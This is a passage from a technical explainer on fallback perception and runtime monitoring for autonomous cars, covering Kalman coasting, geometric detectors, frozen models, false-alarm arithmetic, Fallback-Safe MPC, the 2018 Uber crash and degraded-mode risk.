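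Li and colleagues' ensemble had errors of 3.1 and 3.7 m in the same tests. Judging from its published scores, it appears to have offered only one path while the other methods offered six, so the comparison is probably unfair. Zong and colleagues did not report separate results for constant velocity. Their own model, which adds simple equations of vehicle motion to a network, did best, with errors of 0.72 and 0.90 m. In a separate test, removing the equations raised its error from 0.85 to 1.01 m. This is some evidence that physical knowledge still helps in new places, but more as part of a learned predictor than as a substitute for one.

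An engineer can partly forecast how well a predictor will transfer to new data. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23. They also measured how much each pair of datasets differed. The error tended to rise with the difference, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The difference depends on the direction of comparison. For example, Waymo's large dataset covers most of what appears in the smaller nuScenes, but not the reverse. Before opening a service in a new town, an operator could use this measure to compare recordings from its streets with the training data.

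### Mixing predictions instead of switching

*Multi-Predictor Fusion* (Veer, Sharma and Pavone, 2023) avoids a hard switch by drawing 20 possible paths from two predictors. One is a neural network, and the other assumes that a driver will avoid collisions, follow the nearest lane and obey the speed limit, in that order of priority. After each new observation, the method moves some weight towards the predictor that fitted that observation better.

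On one of three datasets, the average error over 4 s was 2.38 m for the network, 1.66 m for the rules and 1.95 m for the mixture. When only the closest of the 20 paths was counted, the errors were 0.87, 0.96 and 0.54 m. On all three datasets, the mixture came between the other two on the first measure and beat both on the second. The rules did worst at junctions, where the nearest lane may turn right while the driver turns left.

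The weights barely changed, with the rules averaging 53% to 54%. With the settings Veer and colleagues used, a predictor that fits the latest observation twice as well rises only from 50% to about 52%. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from including both kinds of path, not from working out which predictor was right. A planner has to avoid all the likely paths to gain from this, which makes it more cautious. The weights also stop changing when the measurements stop, as they do in an IMM filter.

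### From known tracks to real detections

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) points out that prediction benchmarks usually assume perfect input from perception. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) measures the effect of imperfect input on two of the pedestrian scenes that Schöller and colleagues used. In one scene, extrapolating people's true positions gave errors of 0.05 m at 0.4 s and 0.39 m at 2 s. A Kalman filter that received detections from a single camera had errors of 0.64 m and 1.46 m at the same times. Extrapolating the unfiltered detections was less accurate than assuming that everyone had stopped.

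Most of the filter's error therefore came from the detections, not from the motion model. The error already exceeded the sample requirement's 0.5 m limit at 0.4 s. The earlier coasting limits started from a position error of 0.2 m, so they don't apply to tracks as poor as these.

Better prediction may not improve the driving either. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that several planners drove no better when they received perfect predictions of other road users' paths. The planners it tested didn't fully use the information. An engineer comparing fallbacks should therefore measure whether the car stops safely with each one, and use prediction error to help find the cause when it doesn't.

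### A procedure for choosing

The engineer can work through six steps for each manoeuvre the car might need:

1. List the failures the fallback must cover, with an estimate of how often each occurs.
2. Write down the outputs the manoeuvre needs, and rule out any candidate that can't supply them.
3. Compare the time the manoeuvre takes with the time each candidate stays reliable.
4. Rule out any candidate that the same cause would disable.
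5. Compare the evidence for the remaining candidates, using scenes in which the primary failed.
6. Measure their computing cost on the car's own hardware while everything else is running.

Computing time comes last because a fast fallback is useless if it fails when the primary does. It is also hard to guess. Veer and colleagues' rule-based predictor took 70 ms per road user on a desktop computer, while their neural network took 17 ms. In Zong and colleagues' tests, the learned predictors took between 10 and 65 ms on a workstation graphics processor. These times are for prediction alone, and a frozen perception model also has to detect the objects.

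The next table applies the steps to the three candidates:

| Primary failure | Kalman predictor | Geometric detector | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late output or crash | Covers a gap of about 0.4 s | Supports a stop, if it has its own processor | Helps only if newer software is the cause |
| Bad release | Covers the switch, but may start from bad tracks | Supports a stop | Best choice, if the stored version lacks the fault |
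| Failed adaptation | Unreliable, because the tracks may have been wrong for some time | Supports a stop | Good choice, but loses useful adaptation |
| Unfamiliar scene | Can't add an object the primary missed | Best choice, within its limits of height, width and range | Helps occasionally |
| Lost lidar | Covers a gap of about 0.4 s | Fails, unless it has a second lidar | Works only if it can run without lidar |
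| Lost camera | Covers a gap of about 0.4 s | Supports a stop | Works only if it can run without that camera |

If no candidate in a row passes every step, the car has no fallback for that failure. The engineer then has to add a sensor, choose a manoeuvre that needs less perception, or lower the car's normal speed.

### Four failures on the example street

The example car is again travelling at 15 m/s, with the cyclist 20 m ahead and the pedestrian hidden behind a van.

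The primary's next object list is due 0.1 s after the last one but arrives 0.3 s late. The tracker has to coast for 0.4 s, during which the car travels 6 m, and the planner has to allow for a position error of about 1.3 m. The late list describes the street as it was 0.3 s earlier, so the tracker must also project it forward, with an allowance of about 0.9 m. If the primary then returns to normal, the car can continue.

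If nothing has arrived after 0.4 s, the car should brake and send the geometric detector's clusters to the same tracker, which then keeps its estimate of the cyclist's velocity. By then, the gap to the cyclist has shrunk to 16 m. If the cyclist keeps riding at 5 m/s, braking at just over 3.1 m/s² is enough. If the planner allows for the cyclist braking too, the car must again brake at about 6.6 m/s². A frozen model is a poor choice here because an overloaded processor would delay it as well.

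**A bad release.** In the earlier example, the new version missed many cyclists at night, and the previous version handled 60 of the 70 scenes that the new one got wrong. The frozen model is clearly the best fallback for this fault, and its classes can support the 15.4 s manoeuvre to the kerb. The car should begin to slow during the switch, since a cyclist may be missing from the coasted list.

An operator will probably discover many bad releases from reports across the fleet rather than from a monitor in one car. It can then reinstall the previous version at the depot, without every car having to keep a second model in memory. Whether a frozen model is worth carrying on the road depends on how often a monitor in the car would detect a bad release during a trip.

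**An unfamiliar scene.** A person is lying in the road, and neither version of the model has trained on such scenes. The Kalman predictor has no track for the person. Suppose the person's outline resembles the 0.4 m box that the lidar detected at 20 m but missed at 22 m. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², starting 0.15 s after it detects the person at 20 m, it reaches them at 3.5 m/s. With a delay of 0.4 s, it reaches them at 7.5 m/s.

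The geometric detector is the best of the three candidates, but it can't prevent this collision at 15 m/s. The car can stop in time only from 14.6 m/s or less with the shorter delay, or 13.3 m/s or less with the longer one. The engineer therefore has to account for low obstacles when setting the car's normal speed, rather than rely on the choice of fallback.

If the lidar fails, the geometric detector stops working, and so does any version of the model that needs lidar. If no other sensor can provide measurements, the car should brake at 6 m/s² or harder as soon as it detects the loss. It needs 24.75 m to stop, which is within the area that the last good list covered and well short of the pedestrian who steps out 35 m ahead. Gentler braking would give people more time to walk into a lane that the car can no longer sense.

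A working radar or camera can keep updating the cyclist's track, which may allow softer braking. The planner should still not assume the road is clear when the camera detector reports no objects, because it missed many objects in the nuScenes comparison.

Sometimes the car will know that the primary's output is wrong but not why. The geometric detector is then the best default if the lidar passes its own checks, because it supports a stop after five of the six failures in the table. The car can reserve the frozen model for cases with a specific sign of a software fault, such as errors that began with an update.

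### What each added layer costs

The example car does best with a sequence of fallbacks. The tracker coasts for up to 0.4 s, then uses the geometric detector's measurements while the car stops. The frozen model takes over only after a bad release or failed adaptation, and mainly when the car needs to do more than stop. The order therefore depends on the failure, and a fixed ranking would sometimes select a fallback that had already failed.

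| Layer | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman predictor | Continuity during a short gap | A store of recent tracks and an age limit for each object |
| Geometric detector | New obstacles during a stop | A working lidar, up to 38 ms per scan in the Perception Simplex study, false alarms and a lower normal speed |
| Frozen model | Classes, signs and traffic lights after a software fault | Memory and processing time for a second large network, an archived package and regular tests |
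| Selector | A different sequence for each failure | Another component that can make the wrong choice |

The number of switches to test also grows quickly with the number of fallbacks. A primary with one fallback has one switch, or two if the car may also switch back. With three fallbacks there are four sources, which gives six pairs and up to 12 switches. The engineer can reduce this number by forbidding some switches, for example by not letting the car return to the primary until it has stopped.

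An extra layer can cause enough new failures to cancel its benefit. Suppose a fleet's monitors catch 1,000 dangerous failures, and the geometric detector alone brings the car to a safe stop in 900. A frozen model that handles half of the remaining 100 would prevent 50 more accidents. But if the selector also sends the frozen model 100 of the cases the detector would have handled safely, and the model fails in 45 of them, the net gain is only five accidents prevented. An engineer should add a layer only if it covers a failure or manoeuvre that the existing layers can't and the car can reliably recognise when to use it.

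Fixed rules based on simple signals, such as a missed deadline or a dead sensor, are easier to verify than a learned selector. Li and colleagues' router uses the same type of scene encoder as the transformer it evaluates, and both were trained on the same data, so an unfamiliar scene could cause errors in both.

### Mobileye's second perception system

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, uses two separate perception channels as its main form of backup, rather than a simple estimator or an old model. Its *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* describes one channel that uses cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. Each has to detect everything the car needs to know about. Many other companies combine all their sensors into a single model of the surroundings, so an error in that model has no independent check.

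Mobileye resolves disagreements between systems with an arrangement it calls primary, guardian and fallback. The guardian checks the primary's decision, and if the guardian rejects that decision, the car uses the fallback's instead. A majority vote between three systems works for a choice with two options, such as whether to brake, but it gives no answer if one system outputs a left turn, another a right turn and the third straight on.

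An accident then requires at least two components to fail together, which is the aim of the design according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025). If the primary is wrong, a working guardian rejects its decision. If the guardian rejects a good decision, the fallback supplies another. If only the fallback is wrong, the car is not using it.

The same talk separates errors that testers can reproduce from rare ones that nobody can predict. Developers have to remove unreasonable risks, such as failing to respond to a baby lying on the road, before release. The redundant components are meant for the rare errors. This division also suits the example car, since no fallback could fully protect the person lying in the road when the car is moving at 15 m/s.

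Two full channels cost much more than a geometric detector, but they cover more failures. If a lidar fails, the camera channel can still supply object classes, signs and traffic lights, so the car may be able to pull over. The pedestrian behind the van remains a problem for both channels. Mobileye argues that, on a similar residential street, a car slow enough to stop for any child who might dash out would block traffic. It concludes that society has to decide how much risk is reasonable there.

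Mobileye's *True Redundancy* also presents the separate channels as an alternative to collecting hundreds of millions of hours of driving data for validation. If two channels each failed independently in one hour out of 10,000, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But the camera and lidar detectors in the nuScenes comparison did not fail independently. An assessor therefore needs measurements of how often Mobileye's own two channels fail together, and also needs to know whether the guardian shares sensors, training data or software with the primary it checks.

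## Detecting the failure, switching over and testing the switch

A fallback helps only if the car switches to it in time. The example car has 0.4 s to detect the failure and switch. The monitor must also avoid triggering a switch while the primary is working, because an unnecessary switch may cause sudden braking in traffic.

### Signals a monitor can use

The simplest signal is a timeout. If the primary should produce a list every 0.1 s, a timer can raise an alarm when 0.2 s have passed without one. This catches crashes and late outputs, but not a wrong list that arrives on time. Sensor checks count lidar returns, compare time stamps and look for frozen or very dark images. They catch a dead lidar or an old camera image, but not an unfamiliar scene recorded by working sensors.

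A monitor can also compare the primary with a second channel. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a review of such monitors, rates comparison with another sensor as very effective for geometric errors, such as a missed obstacle. It works less well for errors of meaning, since a lidar can't confirm what a sign says. It also fails when both channels make the same mistake. In a road test in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a person partly hid a stop sign from a car approaching at 25 mph (11 m/s). At first, none of the predictions being compared included the sign, so a monitor that checks for disagreement would not have raised an alarm.

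Innovation tests, such as the NIS check for Kalman filters, show when new measurements no longer fit the existing tracks. The mismatch may come from a failing detector or just from a driver braking hard. An object that the detector has never found has no track and produces no innovation, so these tests can't reveal that it was missed.

The last group of signals measures how unfamiliar the input is. Some monitors use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild normal images, and raise an alarm when it rebuilds a new image badly. But two networks trained on the same data can learn different features, so an image that is hard for the autoencoder may be easy for the detector, or vice versa. Other monitors examine the detector's internal activations, which are closer to the source of an error, though Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layers to use. Monitors based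 on the network's output confidence take little compute, but they are better at detecting unusual data than actual mistakes.

Ferreira and colleagues want researchers to judge monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions, because a model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. Some of them ran such a test on image classifiers and found that most detectors of unfamiliar inputs gave many false alarms and missed many errors.

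Using several frames can help detect failures, because perception often gets worse gradually as sensors degrade or objects become hidden. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a lidar detector's activations over time to find missed objects. On nuScenes, it separated failures from normal operation better than an otherwise identical single-frame monitor.

The times in this table are rough estimates for the example car, at ten frames a second:

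| Signal | Time to an alarm | Main failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 0.1 s after the output was due | Wrong output that arrives on time |
| Sensor check | 0.1 s | Unfamiliar scene, software fault |
| Second channel | 0.1 to 0.3 s | Mistake that both channels make |
| Innovation test, averaged over ten measurements | Up to 1 s | Object without a track |
| Unfamiliar-input score | 0.1 s or more | Error on an ordinary scene |

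The averaged innovation test is too slow for a 0.4 s budget. It can still trigger more cautious driving before a failure, such as a larger gap to the vehicle ahead.

### Finding a failing estimator by its jitter

A car or drone also has to estimate its own motion, and that estimate can fail while its reported uncertainty stays small. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Engineers often tune the assumed sensor noise to get good performance, so the noise values no longer describe the real errors. The estimator can also treat a discrepancy as a bias in its inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, so the remaining errors look small even though the estimated position is wrong.

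Their monitor uses the estimated velocity, not the reported uncertainty. A drone's real motion consists mostly of slow changes, below about 3 Hz. When the sensor readings conflict, the estimate becomes jittery, which adds power at higher frequencies. The monitor splits the last 1 s of estimated velocities into frequencies, adds up the power above a cut-off and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

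Lanegger and colleagues tested this on 23 minutes of outdoor flight with three estimators, each combining an inertial sensor with a camera, a lidar or a radar. They divided the data into 0.1 s windows and labelled an estimator as faulty when the other two agreed and it differed from both by more than 0.2 m/s. They hand-labelled the segments in which several estimators failed.

| Estimator | Cut-off | Faulty windows detected | Alarms that were correct |
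|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with one setting | 4 Hz | 50% | 78% |
| Camera | 10 Hz | 60% | 72% |
| Lidar | 25 Hz | 58% | 84% |
| Radar | 25 Hz | 51% | 61% |

An engineer can set the monitor without any recorded failures. With a threshold that 1.5% of healthy windows exceeded, it detected 57% of the lidar estimator's faulty windows, and 86% of its alarms were correct. For the camera estimator, detection fell to 45%, probably because that estimator tends to drift slowly without much jitter. The monitor is also weak at detecting a complete loss of sensor data, which a timeout catches easily.

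A monitor that misses about half of the faulty windows can only supplement other checks. It is also slow for a car, because a new fault at first affects only a small part of the 1 s of data it checks.

### Why most alarms are false

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per second sounds low, but it produces 3.6 alarms an hour. Suppose the primary fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 99% of those failures. Over 1,000 hours the car gets about 3,600 false alarms and one real one. If *r* is the number of failures per second, *c* the coverage and *f* the number of false alarms per second, the probability that an alarm is real is:

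P(failure | alarm) = *c*·*r* / (*c*·*r* + *f*)

About 0.03% of this monitor's alarms are real. Even if missing a failure did 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, stopping would be worthwhile only if more than about 0.1% of alarms were real. This monitor is therefore too sensitive to trigger an emergency stop by itself. For half of its alarms to be real, it could give only about one false alarm in 1,000 hours.

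The high share of correct alarms in the drone tests likewise depends on how common failures were in the recordings. If only one window in 10,000 were faulty, only about four in every 1,000 alarms from the lidar setting with 1.5% false positives would be correct.

Requiring two alarms in a row helps if false alarms are independent. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per second is about one in 10,000 checks, so two in a row would occur about once in 2,800 hours. But false alarms usually come in clusters, because the same spray or low sun affects consecutive frames. If half of all false alarms continued into the next frame, the car would still get 1.8 pairs of false alarms an hour. Each extra frame also delays braking.

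It is better to match the response to the strength of the evidence. After a weak alarm, the car could release the accelerator and check the geometric detector's list. It would brake hard only if a second signal confirmed the problem or a timeout left no doubt, so a false alarm would slow the car only a little.

The monitor can also ignore errors that don't affect safety. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rates a missed object by the hardest braking needed to avoid it, and a false object by the speed the car loses because of it. On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. The example car must brake at 1.9 m/s² to stop for a stationary object 60 m ahead and at 3.75 m/s² for one 30 m ahead, so missing the nearer object is more urgent. On the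 road, the monitor can rate a missed object only if another channel has detected it. Kaul and colleagues intend the ratings for sorting recorded errors and say the ratings can't replace tests in which the car reacts to its own perception.

### A planner that always has a way out

Even a perfect alarm is useless if the car is already in a position from which the fallback can't save it. Fallback-Safe MPC, which Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone present in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, keeps the car out of such positions. In model predictive control (MPC), a planner works out the best sequence of actions over a short period, carries out the first one and then plans again.

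At every step, this planner calculates two plans. The normal plan uses the perception system's estimate. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable when perception fails, such as wheel speed. It must meet three conditions:

- It keeps the vehicle safe at every step, for every disturbance and perception error within stated limits.
- It ends in a recovery region, a set of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without perception. For a drone, this could be standing on the ground in a field.
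- Its first action is the same as the normal plan's.

The third condition makes the switch safe. Because the vehicle carries out the shared action, it is still on the fallback plan if an alarm comes one step later, and it can continue with that plan's next action. If the planner can't find a new fallback plan, the previous one is still valid.

Sinha and colleagues set the threshold for the monitor's anomaly score by conformal prediction, which uses past examples to bound the error rate without assuming a particular distribution. They record test runs with known true positions and note the score when the perception error first exceeds its limit. Suppose 99 runs contain such a fault and the engineer chooses a tolerance δ of 5%. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current score is higher than the fifth lowest of the 99 recorded scores. If a new fault is like the recorded ones, its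 score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the monitor misses about 5% of faults.

With *n* recorded faults, the guarantee for a whole run is:

P(safe throughout) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(*n* + 1) − *TV*

*TV* measures how much the faults that occur in use differ from the recorded ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the engineer collects the data in the same conditions and with the same planner as in use. If conditions change, nobody can calculate it without further assumptions, so a new kind of failure may leave the car without a useful guarantee. The guarantee also requires that the fallback measurements stay accurate, the disturbances stay within their limits, and a fallback plan exists at the start.

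Stronger guarantees require more recorded failures. Limiting the total risk to 5% takes at least 19, and limiting it to 0.1% takes at least 999. The number doesn't depend on the size of the neural network, so calibrating the monitor takes much less data than retraining the network.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings and exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The share of missed faults stayed below the bound at every setting, and the monitor raised almost no false alarms at a risk tolerance of 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

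In another simulation, a drone crossed a road on which it must not land. The planner kept a landing place within reach on one side, slowed down, and then switched to a landing place on the other side. With a simpler planner, which looked for a landing place only after perception had failed, the drone crashed onto the road. The drone had a perfect monitor in these runs, so they test planning but not fault detection.

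For the example car, the recovery region could be standing still in its lane. At 15 m/s the car needs 24.75 m for a blind stop at 6 m/s², and a cyclist riding at 5 m/s might stop within 3.1 m. The planner would therefore keep the car at least about 21.7 m behind the cyclist, farther than the 20 m assumed so far. The parked vans are a harder problem because, if someone could step out from behind any of them during a blind stop, there may be no valid fallback plan except at very low speed.

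### Measuring whether the fallback can still recover

In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict directly whether a fallback controller will restore a walking robot's balance. The monitor estimates how close the robot would get to standing still within 3 s under that controller, and switches if the predicted outcome is poor or too uncertain. To find out where balance becomes impossible to recover, they repeatedly pushed a simulated robot into situations the monitor hadn't yet learned.

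In simulation, the normal walking controller received noisy and interrupted sensor data. The robot fell in 35% of trials without the monitor and 11% with it. The monitor intervened in 93% of these trials, so the robot often had to interrupt its task. With a healthy controller, the monitor raised no alarms during undisturbed walking. Under the strongest pushes, it reduced falls only from 12.2% to 8.9%. In those trials, the monitor predicted a fall with high confidence an average of 0.58 s before the robot's torso hit the ground, which may be long enough to soften the fall.

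An engineer could train a similar monitor for the example car to estimate whether the car can still stop safely using the geometric detector. The training would need realistic traffic, which is harder to simulate than a push.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause was the human operator being distracted by a phone, and that poor safety management at Uber contributed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also explains why the software didn't brake, although it first detected the woman 5.6 s before impact.

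| Time before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Changes between vehicle and other | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
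| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the class changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it never combined its many measurements of the woman's position into a path across the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk unless it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for 1 s. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was expected to intervene but received no alert until the delay ended. By then, the car could no longer stop in time. The software was designed not to brake fully just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the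 woman at 39 mph (17.4 m/s).

Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the suppression began. Braking at once at the software's maximum of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 8 m/s. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. With that limit, the impact speed would still have been about 15.5 m/s, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 10 m/s.

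The car also had a working fallback, Volvo's built-in emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands to follow if both sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (4.5 m/s) in the other three.

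Uber later changed the radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo on priority rules so that both systems could run together. It also began keeping an object's history when the object's class changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash with newer software, the car braked more than 4 s before the original impact and avoided the collision. The NTSB reports that, according to Uber, removing the suppression did not increase false alarms. By then, however, Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

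### Handing over to the fallback

The fallback should already be running when the alarm comes, because loading a program and waiting for its first results could use up the whole time budget. The planner also needs fixed rules for conflicting commands. For braking, it can apply the stronger command. This rule doesn't work for steering, so one component's steering commands must have priority.

Next, the tracker restarts from a stored state that predates the fault, as a Kalman predictor should. If the fault may have begun 0.4 s before the alarm and the fallback's first measurement arrives 0.4 s after it, the tracker must predict 0.8 s ahead. The standard deviation of a car's predicted position along the road is then 0.42 m with the settings used for the Kalman predictor. If the car has braked at 8 m/s² throughout, the prediction is wrong by 2.6 m. A gate set at three standard deviations would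 reject the fallback's correct measurement, even after allowing for 0.2 m of measurement noise. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.83 m is just enough for the tracker to accept the measurement.

The tracker should also keep each object's identity through the switch. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tested what happens when the vehicle ahead briefly disappears from the object list. If the vehicle was missing for more than 0.4 s, the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking started an average of 0.6 s late, and 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision.

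A geometric detector can cause the same problem because it may report a different class or none at all. The tracker should match objects by position and motion, and keep each object's history even if its class changes or is missing. If a match is uncertain, the tracker should keep both the old track and the new one until further measurements show whether they belong to the same object.

### When to switch back

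If the monitor's score stays near its threshold, the car might switch back and forth several times a second. Each switch adds a new error to the tracks, and the car may brake and accelerate in turn. The usual remedy is two thresholds and a waiting time. For example, the car could switch to the fallback when the score exceeds 0.8 and return to the primary only after the score has stayed below 0.5 for 10 s.

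The robot system MINT doesn't switch back during a task. *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests it on kitchen tasks in which a robot loses one or more cameras. MINT replaces the missing view with predicted images for as long as they pass a set of checks. If the wrist camera still works, for example, MINT also predicts that camera's view and compares it with the real one. After the first failed check, it stops using the predictions for the rest of the task, and the robot continues with its remaining cameras, as its controller was trained to do.

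MINT's score combines success with all cameras and the share of that success the robot keeps when some cameras fail. With one controller, the score rose from 0.23 to 0.46 on pick-and-place tasks. Much of the gain came from training with missing cameras. The predicted images added about 0.1 to the score when both outside cameras failed early, but nothing when all cameras failed. Jiang and colleagues did not compare permanent withdrawal with a rule that lets predictions return, so the main results don't show which is better. Permanent withdrawal prevents repeated switching, and it suits a coasted track, which only gets worse until a new measurement arrives.

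Sinha and colleagues don't allow a return to normal operation either, because their guarantee covers only the first fault. For a car that stops within seconds, this costs little. Once it is stationary, it should return to the primary only if:

- the cause of the alarm is known and has gone;
- the primary passes a replay of recorded scenes;
- its live output has agreed with the fallback's for a set time;
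- the fallback itself is still working, in case the primary fails again.

A single late output needs none of these checks if the tracker covers it by coasting, but several late outputs within a minute should count as a failure.

### Testing the switch

Engineers test the switch by deliberately causing failures, a method called fault injection. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench that connects real driving hardware to a simulated world. The bench delays or drops sensor frames, shifts the sensors' assumed positions and angles, and flips bits in the processors so that the errors spread through later calculations. This tests the whole chain from the fault to the car's movement.

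Testers can also inject faults at a later stage. To test Synergistic Simplex, Bansal and colleagues recorded the learned driver's actions on a clear road and replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the driver had missed it. This gives every design the same failure, so any difference in the outcome comes from the safety mechanism. But this method can't show how often real faults cause such a miss, or whether a sensor check would catch them.

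The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. In the kitchen tests, the controller without MINT kept 16% of its success on the picking and placing tasks when it lost the wrist camera 30% of the way through, and 34% when the loss came 60% of the way through. A car needs tests with faults during braking, turning and lane changes as well as on a straight road. For each test, the engineer should record when the fault began, when the alarm came, when the fallback's first output arrived and when the car began to brake.

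Testing the monitor alone can miss the more common problem, which is a fallback that takes over but can't recover. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined simulated trips that failed after an injected fault despite a monitor. Late or missing detection contributed to only 30% of these failures. In most cases the fallback had already taken over, but couldn't recover in dense traffic or with awkwardly placed checkpoints.

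An engineer can measure whether an alarm is useful by running the same scene with and without a response to it. *Dual Stress* (2026) did this for 85 simulated collisions that its new warning signal had predicted. Full braking from the moment of the alarm prevented 82 of them. The experiment doesn't yet include a comparison with braking at times when there is no alarm. Hard braking prevents many collisions whenever it starts, so without that comparison we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the alarm's timing.

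In shadow running, the fallback processes live data on the road while the primary controls the car. This shows how often the monitor raises false alarms and how often the fallback and the primary disagree in ordinary traffic. It doesn't show how the car would behave under the fallback's control.

Only a forced switchover tests the whole process. Engineers can force most switchovers on a test track. In service, a car can switch briefly to its fallback each day while parked, with recorded scenes as input and the brakes responding to the fallback's commands.

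### Why an unused fallback decays

A fallback that runs only in an emergency can be broken for months without anyone noticing. A cable may have corroded, or an update may have changed a message format. Suppose such hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ and the operator tests the fallback every *T* hours. A fault is equally likely to occur at any time between two tests, so it stays hidden for *T*/2 on average. The average share of time for which the fallback is unavailable is therefore about:

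*U* ≈ λ*T*/2

This holds while λ*T* is well below 1 and repairs are quick. With 10⁻⁴ faults per hour, or one in 10,000 hours:

| Time between tests | Average unavailability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 5% |
| 168 hours (a week) | 0.84% |
| 24 hours | 0.12% |

The unavailability adds to the fallback's own failure rate. If a working fallback fails on 1% of the occasions when the car needs it, the total failure rate is about 6% with testing every 1,000 hours and about 1.1% with daily testing.

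These figures assume that the test finds every fault, but a check that the fallback's program is running won't reveal that its lidar has moved out of position. Suppose the daily test finds only 90% of faults, and the rest stay hidden until a full inspection once a year. The average unavailability is then about 4.5%, almost all of it from the faults that the daily test can't find. Making the daily test more thorough would therefore help far more than running it twice a day.

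Another reason to keep the fallback running continuously is that a software crash in it can then stay hidden for only a fraction of a second. Continuous running doesn't test the connection to the brakes or the rule that decides which command has priority, so these need regular tests of their own. The monitor does too, because a monitor that has stopped working raises no alarms, just like one that has found nothing wrong. The operator can feed it a recorded failure at every start and keep the car parked if no alarm follows.

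## How degraded operation changes safety

After a successful switch to the fallback, the car drives with weaker perception, but this can still be much safer than suddenly losing the ability to drive. The example car can clear a junction or reach the kerb instead of stopping in front of crossing traffic, and it can slow gradually enough for other drivers to react.

A car that can keep driving after a fault will spend more time on the road with weakened perception. If it drives almost normally, people may not notice what it has lost. The operator also has less reason to repair the fault promptly while the car still runs, and a second fault may disable the fallback before the first is repaired.

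### An exposure model

Let *f* be the share of driving time that a car spends in degraded mode, and *k* the accident risk per hour in that mode as a multiple of the normal risk. Compared with a car that never enters degraded mode, the relative risk is:

*R* = (1 − *f*) + *f*·*k*

With *k* = 10, an *f* of 1% gives a relative risk of 1.09, and an *f* of 5% gives 1.45.

A time limit works by reducing *f*. Suppose the car enters degraded mode once in every 100 hours of driving and *k* is 10:

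| What the car does next | Time in degraded mode | *f* | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls over | 15.4 s | 0.004% | 1.0004 |
| Drives to a depot | 400 s | 0.11% | 1.01 |
| Finishes a half-hour trip | 30 min | 0.5% | 1.045 |
| Finishes a ten-hour shift | 10 h | 10% | 1.9 |

Leaving the fault unrepaired for one shift adds 90 times as much risk as driving to the depot.

The model's accuracy depends on how accurately the logs record when the car was degraded. Suppose the logs show 1% of driving time in degraded mode with *k* = 10, but the car spends another 1% with poor perception that its monitor misses. The car doesn't slow down during that time, so *k* might be 30. The true relative risk would then be 1.38, rather than the 1.09 calculated from the logs.

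Operators can't easily measure *k* on the road either. If serious accidents normally happen once in 100,000 hours, driving 1,000 hours in degraded mode without one shows, with 95% confidence, only that *k* is below about 300. Estimates of *k* therefore have to come mostly from simulation, track tests and counts of near misses.

### What driving slowly achieves

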